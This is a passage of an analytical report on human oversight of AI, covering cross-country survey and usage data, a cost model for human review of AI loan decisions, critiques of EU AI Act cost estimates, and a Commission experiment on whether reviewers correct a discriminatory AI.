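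Trust varies more from country to country. Gillespie and colleagues measured it by asking, for example, how willing people are to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. On a seven-point scale, country averages ran from 3.2 in Finland to 5.3 in Nigeria. The two groups of economies overlap, with Norway (4.4) scoring higher than Mexico (4.2).

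The same survey gives little evidence that low trust in AI reflects a wish for more control. Agreement that safeguards matter was lowest in Japan, at 69%, and highest in Nigeria and Türkiye, at 89%. Nigerians trust AI the most, and Japanese respondents are among the least trusting. Perhaps people care more about safeguards on things they expect to use. Or people in some countries may agree more readily with any survey statement, which would raise both the trust and safeguard scores.

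The samples also differ between countries. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 31% in Germany, because online panels in emerging economies tend to reach people who are better educated, more urban and richer than the general population. The gap between emerging and advanced economies persisted after the researchers controlled for age and education, but those controls don't cover every difference between panel members and the general population, such as interest in technology.

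Attitudes can also change quickly. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who said safeguards mattered rose from 72% to 80% in two years, while trust in AI fell.

### Control, connection and reliance

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) offer a cultural explanation for such differences in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They draw on a distinction in psychology between an independent view of the self, in which people stand apart from their surroundings and try to shape them, and an interdependent view, in which people are part of their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research associates the independent view with European Americans, the interdependent view with Chinese people, and a mixture of the two with African Americans. The researchers therefore predicted that European Americans would care more about controlling AI and Chinese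 people more about feeling connected to it.

The main study analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or one that detects errors on an assembly line. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to feel connected to it.

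Both predictions held. European Americans rated control 0.49 points higher than Chinese participants did (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.77), and Chinese participants rated connection 1.20 points higher. Cultural group accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings of control and 17% in ratings of connection.

Chinese participants considered control important, though less so than European Americans did. The average rating across all participants was 4.01, which implies averages of about 4.2 for European Americans and 3.7 for Chinese participants. The difference looked larger when participants had to choose between paired descriptions of an ideal AI. 76% of Chinese participants preferred an AI with autonomy to one with little autonomy, compared with 28% of European Americans. But a forced choice can turn a mild preference into a large gap in percentages.

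There are other reasons for caution. The Chinese participants were younger (32 on average, against 40 for the European Americans), and 70% of them were men. Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. More importantly for oversight, none of the six scenarios involved an AI refusing someone something. A person who wants a spontaneous home assistant might still insist that a clerk sign every loan refusal.

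The Melbourne survey, which had a much larger sample, allows a rough check. On a seven-point scale, Chinese respondents rated the importance of the safeguards at 5.8 on average and Americans at 5.5, the reverse of the difference Ge and colleagues found. This makes it hard to claim that people in China care less about checks on AI in general. It doesn't refute Ge and colleagues, because the scale combines human override with safeguards such as staff training, and the American sample was not limited to European Americans.

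*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how far people rely on a machine's advice. The study recruited 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

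Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. This figure includes switches to the right answer and rounds in which the suggestion matched the person's earlier answer, so it is not a rate of automation bias. People followed a human analyst more often than an AI when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in training.

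Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on experience, which they measured with an index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. The predicted chance of switching after an AI's suggestion was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They attribute this to complete novices distrusting AI, people who know a little overestimating it, and experts knowing its limits. The estimate for people with the most background is based on few participants, as only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

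Horowitz and Kahn's published analysis covers nine countries but doesn't rank them by reliance on AI. They controlled for nationality, removing average differences between countries to isolate the effect of experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* adds some support for the role of experience, since its military cadets had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. Because it compares a military academy with the public, it can't confirm or refute a difference between countries. A proper replication of the cultural finding would give people in several countries the same consequential decision, such as a loan refusal, and let them spend time or money on a human check.

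### What people delegate to Claude

Usage records avoid some of the problems of surveys because they show what people did. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes statistics on how people in different countries use it. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations from the free version and the "Pro" subscription during one week in August 2025, and located them by internet address.

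Claude itself sorted the conversations into five patterns, which the researchers grouped under two headings:

- Automation covers conversations in which the user hands over a complete task with little back-and-forth ("directive"), or hands it over and supplies feedback as needed ("feedback loop").
- Augmentation covers conversations in which the user asks for explanations, works through a task together with Claude, or asks it to check their own work.

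A raw comparison of countries would mislead because people delegate some tasks more than others, and the mix of tasks varies by country. Over half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. The researchers therefore calculated an expected automation share for each country based on its mix of tasks. For example, if users worldwide delegated 60% of coding tasks and 30% of study tasks, a country that used Claude equally for both would have an expected share of 45%. If its users delegated 52%, the mix of tasks wouldn't explain the extra seven points.

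They measured adoption as a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored 7.0, the United States 3.62 and India 0.27. Finally, they removed what the expected share predicted from both adoption and automation, and compared what remained.

Each additional point of adoption went with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower. If two countries had the same mix of tasks but differed in adoption as much as India and the United States do, this predicts that the country using Claude less would delegate more, with an automation share about ten points higher. The relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation between countries, so many countries differ considerably from what it predicts.

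Appel and colleagues found this counterintuitive. They speculate that culture and economic conditions might partly explain it, or that early adopters everywhere tend to delegate more, and they call for further research.

Delegating a task in a chat also doesn't mean giving up oversight. A lawyer who tells Claude to draft a whole letter and then reads every line before sending it has delegated the task but kept prior approval. A student who goes back and forth with Claude for an hour and believes everything it writes counts as collaborating. Feedback loops count as automation even though a person corrects the work along the way. The conversation also ends before the user decides what to do with the output, which is when most human oversight would take place.

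The results also depend on which model classifies the conversations. When the researchers classified the August conversations with an older Claude model, the worldwide automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference is large, given that countries as far apart as India and the United States differ by about ten points. A classifier may also make different errors in Hindi than in English.

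The next edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) covers November 2025 and adds a separate measure of how much autonomy users give Claude. This is sensible because a user who asks for a page to be translated hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide. Claude itself rates autonomy by answering questions about anonymised transcripts, so the measure still doesn't cover what users do after the conversation.

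The same edition shows that delegation varied widely within a year. Directive conversations made up 27% of use in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as persistent memory and file creation, may have drawn people back towards working with Claude step by step. The rise and the fall were each about as large as the predicted gap between India and the United States. Cultures don't change that fast, so product design and the make-up of the user base must matter a great deal.

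### Culture, income or experience

The cultural theory makes no clear prediction about the Claude data. People with an interdependent view of the self should delegate more if they care less about control, but if they want to feel connected to AI, they should talk with it more, which the classifier would count as collaboration. Either result could therefore be read as support for the theory. Anthropic's comparison of countries does not include China, the obvious test case. South Korea and Singapore are among the five countries that use Claude most relative to their population, which puts them at the collaborative end of the fitted line, along with Australia and New Zealand.

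Income is a strong alternative explanation for the differences in delegation between countries. Across countries, 1% more economic output per working-age person goes with about 0.7% more use of Claude, and income alone accounts for 71% of the variation in adoption. The analysis of delegation adjusts for tasks but not for income, so the differences could be due to anything that comes with wealth. For example, a subscription costs a larger share of an Indian salary than of an American one, which might lead people in India to save the tool for work they want it to finish.

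The people who use Claude in a low-adoption country are also unusual within that country. According to Anthropic, early adopters in poorer countries tend to be students or technical users with specific, valuable applications, while people in rich countries come to use it for casual and personal purposes too. Adjusting for tasks can't fully correct for this. A professional and a hobbyist may both ask Claude to fix the same bug, but the professional may hand over the job because they can quickly recognise a bad fix.

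Experience with AI could make people rely on it more or less. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found would predict less reliance in places where many people know AI well, which matches the pattern between countries. Yet from January to August 2025, as people worldwide gained experience with Claude, they delegated more to it. Appel and colleagues suggest that one reason is learning by doing, as people who get good results start to hand over bigger jobs. In the Melbourne survey, employees with more AI literacy said they checked AI's output more critically, while those with more trust in AI said they checked it less. People in emerging economies report both higher AI literacy and more trust, so the net effect on checking is hard to predict.

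Translation is a smaller problem for the cultural finding on connection than for the one on control. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate their questions and other translators turn them back into English, which catches plain errors. It may not catch a word for "control" that sounds harsher in one language than in another, and such a difference might produce part of a half-point gap on a five-point scale. The African American participants answered in the same language as the European Americans and live under the same federal laws. The two groups did not differ significantly on control, but African Americans rated connection 0.53 points higher, which gives the finding on connection some support that translation can't explain.

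Comparing Anthropic's data with the Melbourne survey shows the limits of relying on a single company's data. In the survey, at least 80% of employees in India and Nigeria said they regularly use AI at work, while most advanced economies were below 50%. In Anthropic's data, India and Nigeria use Claude at about a quarter and a fifth, respectively, of the rate their populations would predict. Both findings can be true because the survey reached mostly educated people online and asked about every AI tool, whereas Anthropic counted conversations with one product and divided by the entire working-age population, including farmers who have never used a chatbot. Neither source shows how Indians in general treat AI.

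Anthropic's country figures also leave out the uses that oversight laws mainly concern. Businesses build Claude into their own software through a separate service, where 77% of use in the September 2025 report was automation, compared with about half in the chatbot. Anthropic did not break down this business use by country. A bank that screens loan applications with Claude would count toward the 77%, but the index doesn't show which countries' banks keep a clerk involved.

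### Whether preferences predict laws or practice

If governments followed public opinion, countries where people consider safeguards more important would have stricter oversight rules. The table lists averages from Gillespie and colleagues alongside the main rules for private companies. The safeguard scores exclude respondents who answered about generative AI.

| Country | Importance of safeguards (1–7) | Trust in AI (1–7) | Consider current rules adequate | Main rule for private companies |
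|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.8 | 5.0 | 69% | Right to refuse solely automated decisions |
| Britain | 5.7 | 3.9 | 33% | Review on request |
| Canada | 5.6 | 3.6 | 27% | No federal AI law |
| United States | 5.5 | 3.8 | 29% | Depends on the state |
| Germany | 5.4 | 3.5 | 33% | GDPR; AI Act duties from December 2027 |
| South Korea | 5.4 | 4.1 | 37% | Supervision of high-impact AI |
| Japan | 5.0 | 3.5 | 23% | No oversight duty |

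Japan fits the idea, with the lowest score and the lightest rules. Germany and South Korea do not, because they have the next-lowest scores but the broadest duties. The differences are small and seven countries are too few for a statistical test, but these results give no sign that a population's attitudes predict its laws.

Public opinion on whether existing rules were adequate is also a poor guide to what governments do. Only a third of British respondents and fewer than a quarter of Japanese respondents thought the rules were adequate, but Britain's Parliament then loosened its rules on automated decisions and Japan's government passed an act without fines. Voters may exert little pressure because few know what the rules are. Worldwide, 83% of respondents were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their country, with awareness ranging from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China.

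Laws don't seem to have shaped opinion much either. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between countries under the EU's AI Act and other advanced economies in people's awareness of AI laws or in how adequate they thought those laws were. They collected their data before the Act's first obligations applied in February 2025, so the finding is weak evidence of how a law in force would affect opinion.

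People's general views on human control are also a poor predictor of how they treat a particular AI output. Among employees, 88% wanted people to have at least half the say in managerial decisions, but 66% of those who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. These are different situations, though, and someone can reasonably check a promotion decision more carefully than an email.

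Employees whose employer had banned generative AI were more likely to report breaches, such as uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools, than those whose employer had no policy (67% versus 33%). Employers may have introduced bans in response to breaches, and employees without a policy have no rule to knowingly break.

### What can be said about efficiency

None of these sources measures how human oversight affects efficiency. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had made work more efficient and 9% said less efficient. Those answers are about AI use in general. The survey did not compare people who must approve each output with those who don't have to, or time anyone's work.

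Its closest result is that employees who reported stronger governance, such as regular monitoring of AI systems and named people accountable for them, used AI slightly less often. An increase of one standard deviation in governance went with a decrease of 0.09 standard deviations in use, after the researchers accounted for literacy, trust and other factors. Oversight might slightly reduce adoption, or cautious industries might have both more governance and less use for AI. In either case, the result doesn't account for the errors that governance prevents.

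Horowitz and Kahn set time limits but analysed how often people changed their answers, so a switch from right to wrong counts the same as a correction. Anthropic's January 2026 data include Claude's estimates of whether it succeeded at each task, and the estimated success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude bases these estimates on the conversation, so they can miss mistakes that a user's boss or customer finds later.

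Even under a generous assumption, the gap in delegation between countries would save little time. If people save ten minutes whenever they delegate a task instead of working through it with Claude, a ten-point gap in delegation would save an average of one minute per conversation. One additional error per hundred conversations would cancel that saving if it took 100 minutes to fix.

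## Models and official estimates of what oversight costs

A clerk who reviews an AI system's decision on a loan may correct a mistake or overturn a correct decision, and the bank pays for the clerk's time either way. A simple model that adds up these effects shows when a human check is worth its cost. It also helps in judging official estimates of oversight costs, which mostly cover staff time and leave out the errors that reviewers correct or introduce.

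### The gain from reviewing one case

Let p be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. L is the loss from one wrong decision, t the review time and w the hourly wage. On average, reviewing one case gains:

p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·L − t·w

The first term is the value of fixing errors, the second is the damage from overturning correct outputs, and the third is the cost of the reviewer's time.

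Suppose a bank's software handles 10,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs €400. Reviewers earn €40 an hour, spend six minutes on each file, correct 40% of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct decisions. They fix 200 of the 500 errors, which saves €80,000. They also overturn 95 of the 9,500 correct decisions, which costs €38,000, and their 1,000 hours of work cost €40,000. Review therefore leaves the bank €2,000 better off, or 20 cents per application.

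These inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them:

| Arrangement | Saved by fixing errors | Lost by overturning correct outputs | Staff cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | €80,000 | €38,000 | €40,000 | €2,000 |
| The same, but reviewers catch 30% | €60,000 | €38,000 | €40,000 | −€18,000 |
| The same as the first row, but at €10 an hour | €80,000 | €38,000 | €10,000 | €32,000 |
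| Review the riskiest fifth, holding 70% of the errors, at €40 an hour | €56,000 | €6,600 | €8,000 | €41,400 |

Full review at €40 an hour breaks even at a catch rate of 39% if the other inputs stay fixed. Catch rates measured in experiments vary widely, so a real team's rate may be lower.

Wrongly overturned outputs cost this bank almost as much as wages do, yet people who argue about oversight rarely mention them. If reviewers spoil more decisions than they fix, review loses money even when their labour is free. To fix more than they spoil, reviewers must be more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, where p is the AI's error rate. That ratio is 19 at a 5% error rate and 99 at 1%. The reviewers in the example are 40 times as likely to overturn a wrong output, so they would do net harm if the bank bought software with a 1% error rate. A sign-off rule that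 saves money today may therefore stop doing so as the software improves, unless reviewers also become more selective about what they overturn.

### Why the same rule can pay in one country and not in another

Wages are the most obvious reason the same oversight rule can have different financial effects across countries. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, reviewing every decision saves money only where reviewers earn less than €22 an hour. A law requiring a clerk to sign every loan decision would then save money where clerks earn €10 an hour and lose money where they earn €40, even if both countries used the same software.

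Losses often rise and fall with local incomes, though. A wrongly refused loan probably costs less in a country where loans are smaller. If clerks earn €10 an hour and each error costs €100, the gain from full review at a 40% catch rate is €500, a quarter of what it was in the richer country. Cheap labour makes review more attractive only where errors cost more relative to wages, as they might when an imported machine is damaged or an injury leaves someone permanently unable to work.

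The AI's error rate may also differ between countries, since software trained mostly on American or Western European records could make more mistakes elsewhere. If the error rate were 8% instead of 5%, full review at €40 an hour would gain €51,200, so this increase matters more in this example than a 75% cut in wages.

The form of oversight the law allows matters even more in this example. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth of applications gains €39,400 more than reviewing all of them. On the other four-fifths, reviewers would fix 60 errors but overturn about 79 correct decisions, so the bank would lose money even if the reviewers were unpaid. Selective review leaves about 377 wrong decisions in total, compared with 395 under full review.

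To review selectively, a bank has to identify the risky cases, for instance from the software's confidence scores. Selective review does better than full review if the chosen fifth of cases contains just 22% of the errors, compared with the 20% expected in a random fifth. But reviewers may have a lower catch rate on risky cases because these are harder, and the software can be confident and wrong. At a catch rate of 30%, selective review would still gain €27,400.

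A requirement that a person make every final decision, as in Canada's directive for its two highest impact levels, rules out this arrangement. Legislators may have good reasons for the requirement, such as the argument from dignity, but it can raise costs more than a large difference in wages does.

A bank's incentive to review cases depends on how much of each loss it bears. If the bank bears €100 of each €400 loss and the applicant bears the rest, full review at €40 an hour costs the bank a net €29,500, although society as a whole gains €2,000. The bank would not review every case unless a law or the threat of lawsuits made it. Since countries differ in how easily people can sue, they differ in how much firms would review voluntarily.

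### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats review time and the catch rate as separate inputs, but reviewers who take longer usually catch more. In the example, going from six to twelve minutes per file costs another €40,000, which is worthwhile only if the catch rate rises by more than 20 percentage points. A clerk who approves every file in 30 seconds corrects no errors and still costs €3,333 per 10,000 files. A government that counted only staff time would rate this as the most efficient form of oversight.

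The model needs a separate term for delay. If waiting for a clerk costs the bank or the applicant 20 cents per file, the delay cancels out the €2,000 gain.

The formula may also undervalue oversight because it treats each error as separate, when software often repeats the same mistake. If the program misreads the income of every self-employed person, a clerk who notices the pattern after ten files and stops the system can prevent hundreds of errors. Supervising the system or reviewing a sample of files provides this benefit without requiring anyone to approve each case.

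### How many reviewers a rule requires

The number of reviewers needed equals the number of cases per hour times the hours per case, plus a reserve for surges. This is Naito's constraint on reviewer time, rearranged to give the number of staff. If the 10,000 applications arrive over a working month of 160 hours, the bank gets 62.5 an hour. If each takes a tenth of an hour to review, they keep an average of 6.25 reviewers busy.

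Seven reviewers could do the work, but files would queue whenever several arrived together. If applications arrive at random and review times vary a lot, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of almost six minutes with seven reviewers and about half a minute with nine. A loan applicant would hardly notice the difference, but it would be obvious to a customer whose card the bank has blocked at a shop counter.

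The reserve also raises the bank's costs. Seven full-time reviewers cost €44,800 a month, which turns the €2,000 gain into a loss of €2,800. Nine cost €57,600, which increases the loss to €15,600. The bank can avoid these losses if the reviewers have other useful work to do between files.

A common rule of thumb is to keep a reserve of reviewers equal to about the square root of the number needed for the average workload. A bank that keeps 6.25 reviewers busy therefore needs 2.5 more, or 40%, while a bank with a hundred times the workload needs 25 on top of 625, or 4%. As a result, the same legal duty costs a small lender more per case than a large one. The rule fails when one event causes many cases at once, such as a power cut that disrupts many driverless cars.

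### The European Commission's estimate

The best-known official figure for the EU's AI Act is €29,277 a year per system. It comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission before it proposed the law. The researchers broke the planned requirements into activities such as meetings, training and checking data. They took standard times for each activity from a German government method and multiplied them by a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average in information and communication. Then they added the cost of extra staff and services:

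| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |

Human oversight accounts for €7,764, or 27% of the total cost. This covers a tenth of a data scientist's working year (€6,400), additional software (€500), and 27 hours of recruiting, installing the software and training staff (€864).

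Renda and colleagues wrote that their standard tables did not suit human oversight, because they didn't know what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, how many existing systems lacked it, or whether firms would have to redesign their software. They checked their assumptions with companies through a workshop and a questionnaire. Some participants said €32 an hour was too low, but the team kept the figure on the grounds that those companies came from richer economies.

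The estimate depends less on the wage than on the assumption that oversight takes a tenth of a post. A tenth of a post is roughly 170 hours a year, enough to review 1,700 files at six minutes each. The bank in the earlier sections, which receives 1,000 applications a day, would use up those hours in two days. Reviewing all of its files would take about 25,000 hours a year and cost €800,000 at the study's own wage, about a hundred times the estimate. But if the bank already employed clerks who read every file, the law might add almost no cost. The estimate of €7,764 is plausible for someone who monitors a system's overall performance, but far too low for someone who must approve a large number of cases in advance.

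The study also ties the cost of oversight to the price of the software. It estimates the cost for €170,000 worth of AI and scales it up or down from there. In one of its examples, a developer sells the same system to three companies for €50,000 each. This method would put the cost of human oversight at about €2,300 a year for each company, even though all three need their own overseers and one may handle a hundred times as many cases as another. Cheap software would get the lowest estimate even if it made millions of decisions.

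Renda and colleagues reduced the costs by up to half to allow for what companies already do, basing the reduction on how much data each sector uses. Data use is a poor guide to how much human oversight a sector already has. By this measure, finance in 2020 was only 17% as well prepared as the IT industry, even though banks have long employed loan officers.

The European Commission reworked these numbers in its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which lists a one-off cost of €6,000–7,000 per application and a recurrent cost of €5,000–8,000 for human oversight by users. The Commission left the recurrent cost out of its total for the EU economy, €100–500 million by 2025, because that total covered only the companies that supply AI. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such analyses, rejected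 the first draft and approved a revised version in March 2021.

Neither calculation subtracts the value of the errors that overseers would catch. This is not a mistake by Renda and colleagues, who set out to measure only compliance costs, but it means that the €7,764 figure is not evidence that human oversight is inefficient.

### The €31 billion estimate

In the summer of 2021, the Center for Data Innovation published a much larger estimate in a press release by Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also estimated that the act would cost a small or mid-sized business with one high-risk system up to €400,000. The center is an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute in Washington.

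Renda's institute, CEPS, replied in September. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the center had apparently applied the study's compliance cost, 17% of the price of a system, to all European spending on AI. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's higher forecast of EU spending from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion.

CEPS objected mainly that the duties apply only to high-risk AI, which the study assumed to be 10% of the market, and that companies already do some of what the law requires. With both adjustments, the study's figures for the same five years total €1.0 billion to €2.4 billion. If human oversight keeps its 27% share of costs, it accounts for about €8.3 billion of the center's total and at most €0.6 billion of the adjusted total.

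CEPS is right that the €31 billion figure does not reflect the law the Commission proposed. The 10% share is an assumption, though, and Renda and colleagues wrote that the true share was unknown. In *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a Wired article, Mueller argued that the dispute depended on how much AI would count as high-risk. The center had placed 35% of the economy in high-risk sectors. CEPS objected that the Act targets particular uses, such as software that grades students, rather than entire sectors. Even at 35%, the adjusted total would be about €8.5 billion, roughly a quarter of €31 billion.

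CEPS thinks the center reached its figure of €400,000 for a small business by adding the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 a year for maintaining one. Such a system is a set of documented procedures for designing and testing products, so the figure has little to do with human oversight. Commission staff told Wired that counting it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. CEPS acknowledged that a start-up without one would face a real cost.

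CEPS was defending its own work, so its reply is not an independent check. Haataja and Bryson critique the Commission's analysis from outside in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* and also comment on the center's report. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of underestimating the costs. They were all arguing about a forecast, years before any company had to comply.

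The forecast is still being cited. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), an October article on a Korean news site, gave an estimate of about €29,300 a year per system and credited it to a technology magazine. This is almost certainly the 2021 figure, rounded, but a reader could easily mistake it for a new measurement that confirms the old one.

The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That equals Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, while their upper estimate for the EU was €726 million. DIGITALEUROPE may have taken the global figure from their study and applied it to Europe. If so, its estimate overstates the European cost more than fourfold.

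### Savings claimed for looser rules

The European Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws in November 2025. Its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the changes would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the entire package, including data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. For AI specifically, eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155b in savings* reports savings of €225 million a year from simpler documentation for small and medium-sized companies.

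Administrative costs are the costs of paperwork, such as keeping records and filing reports. They exclude the wages of people who review decisions, so these estimates include no savings from reduced human oversight. The final amendments kept the oversight duties for most high-risk systems but postponed them. By the 2021 estimate, the 16-month delay for uses such as hiring and credit would save a company about €10,400 per system in oversight costs, if it would otherwise have hired someone. The official savings do not subtract the value of any corrections those overseers would have made during the delay.

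The largest figure claimed for a single company comes from DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), which says that exempting machines from a second safety assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The Commission reportedly calculated in April 2026 that the Act would add €23,850–40,400 in costs for some systems already under product safety rules. This estimate comes from the Korean article, which takes it from an opinion piece by a fellow of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank. The two figures may cover different things, but that alone probably doesn't fully explain a fifteenfold gap.

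According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission can now add requirements for high-risk AI under the separate law on machinery. Machine makers may therefore still face some oversight duties, which could bring back some of the cost.

*The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, argues that the Commission's proposals lacked a comprehensive impact assessment and relied on "overly simplistic and one-sided cost savings estimates". The formula above shows why one-sided estimates mislead. Abolishing full review would save the bank €40,000 in wages but leave it €2,000 worse off overall.

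No official check of the AI Act's cost estimates is due before 2029, the year for which the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules an evaluation of the Act. By then, the high-risk duties for hiring and credit will have applied for one or two years, and those for AI in regulated products for less time.

Britain's government made a similar claim for its Data (Use and Access) Act, announcing in October 2024 that the law would boost the economy by £10 billion over ten years. The Act also sets up digital identity services and a map of underground pipes and cables, so the £10 billion isn't the value of looser rules on automated decisions alone. The figure doesn't show the saving from fewer human reviews or the cost of the errors those reviews would have caught. The new rules on automated decisions have applied only since February 2026, so it is too early to compare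 the forecast with results.

The formula can at least show what the British change might be worth to a lender that used to review every decision. Suppose applicants contest 300 of the 10,000 decisions, each review takes 20 minutes, and 100 of the contested decisions are wrong. With the same wage, catch rate and rate of wrong overturns as before, review on request gains €11,200, compared with €2,000 for full review. It gains more than full review if at least 44 of the 300 contested decisions are wrong. The lender saves €36,000 in wages, but 462 decisions end up wrong instead of 395. Some of the 67 additional mistakes will involve people who didn't know they could complain, and others will involve borrowers whom the software should have refused and who have no reason to complain.

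### Claims about competitiveness

Politicians and lobbyists often say that oversight rules make a country less competitive. The best-known advocate of this view in Europe is Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on competitiveness for the Commission in 2024. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) quotes the report's warning that excessive regulatory burdens can hold European companies back. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Draghi later called for suspending the AI Act's high-risk rules and said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European businesses by 20% relative to American ones. That figure covers only data and doesn't measure the cost of having people check decisions.

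In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they are major suppliers of AI in Europe. Chinese firms sell very little AI there and can spend the money on research instead. Nagrath gives no compliance cost per system and relies mainly on the size of potential fines, which depend on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. Microsoft's maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties, 3% of turnover, would be about $8.5 billion.

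That is the maximum for companies that break the law, and it is a poor guide to what complying would cost. Chinese companies would face the same duties if they sold high-risk systems in Europe. They pay less because they have few European customers and so earn little revenue there. More importantly for human oversight, much of the labour falls on deployers. When a Dutch bank uses American software to score loans, the bank pays the people who oversee the software.

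Interviews give a better idea of what bothers companies, but not of how much it costs them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews and a workshop, found broad support for the EU AI Act's aims. Human oversight was a recurring concern, and the brief recommends updating the provisions on it. Its main proposals are to clarify the rules and resolve overlaps between laws.

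The argument that regulation puts companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals is weaker for human oversight than for many other rules, because most high-risk uses of AI serve local people. A bank in Amsterdam competes for Dutch borrowers with other lenders that must follow the same rules. A sign-off requirement raises everyone's costs and probably the price of loans, but it gives foreign lenders no advantage in that market. A European company that sells hiring software worldwide is more exposed, because it has to design for Article 14 of the EU AI Act at home, while a rival may serve only countries without such a rule. Even then, the company pays to build the override function once, and its customers pay the staff who decide when to use it.

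## Laboratory experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

A bank rarely knows how many of an AI system's errors its reviewers catch or how many correct outputs they overturn. Experimenters can measure both because they know the correct answer to each case they give reviewers.

### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether people who hire and lend for a living would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a "loan" of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to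 300, and chose how much to repay.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals, about half in each country, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see the fair AI's grades and 477 to see the discriminatory AI's grades. They told the last two groups which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did more sums or repaid more.

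Most participants made little use of the advice. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract that people followed the advice "in 55% of cases", which sounds like an overall rate, but in the paper this figure describes only the strongest recommendations. The EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* that people were just as likely to follow either AI, which is accurate but could give the impression that they usually followed the advice.

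The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants participants chose with those the AI recommended. The lending figures are points repaid on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are completed sums:

| Task and AI | Chosen by people without AI | Chosen by people with AI | Recommended by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
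| Lending, fair AI | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

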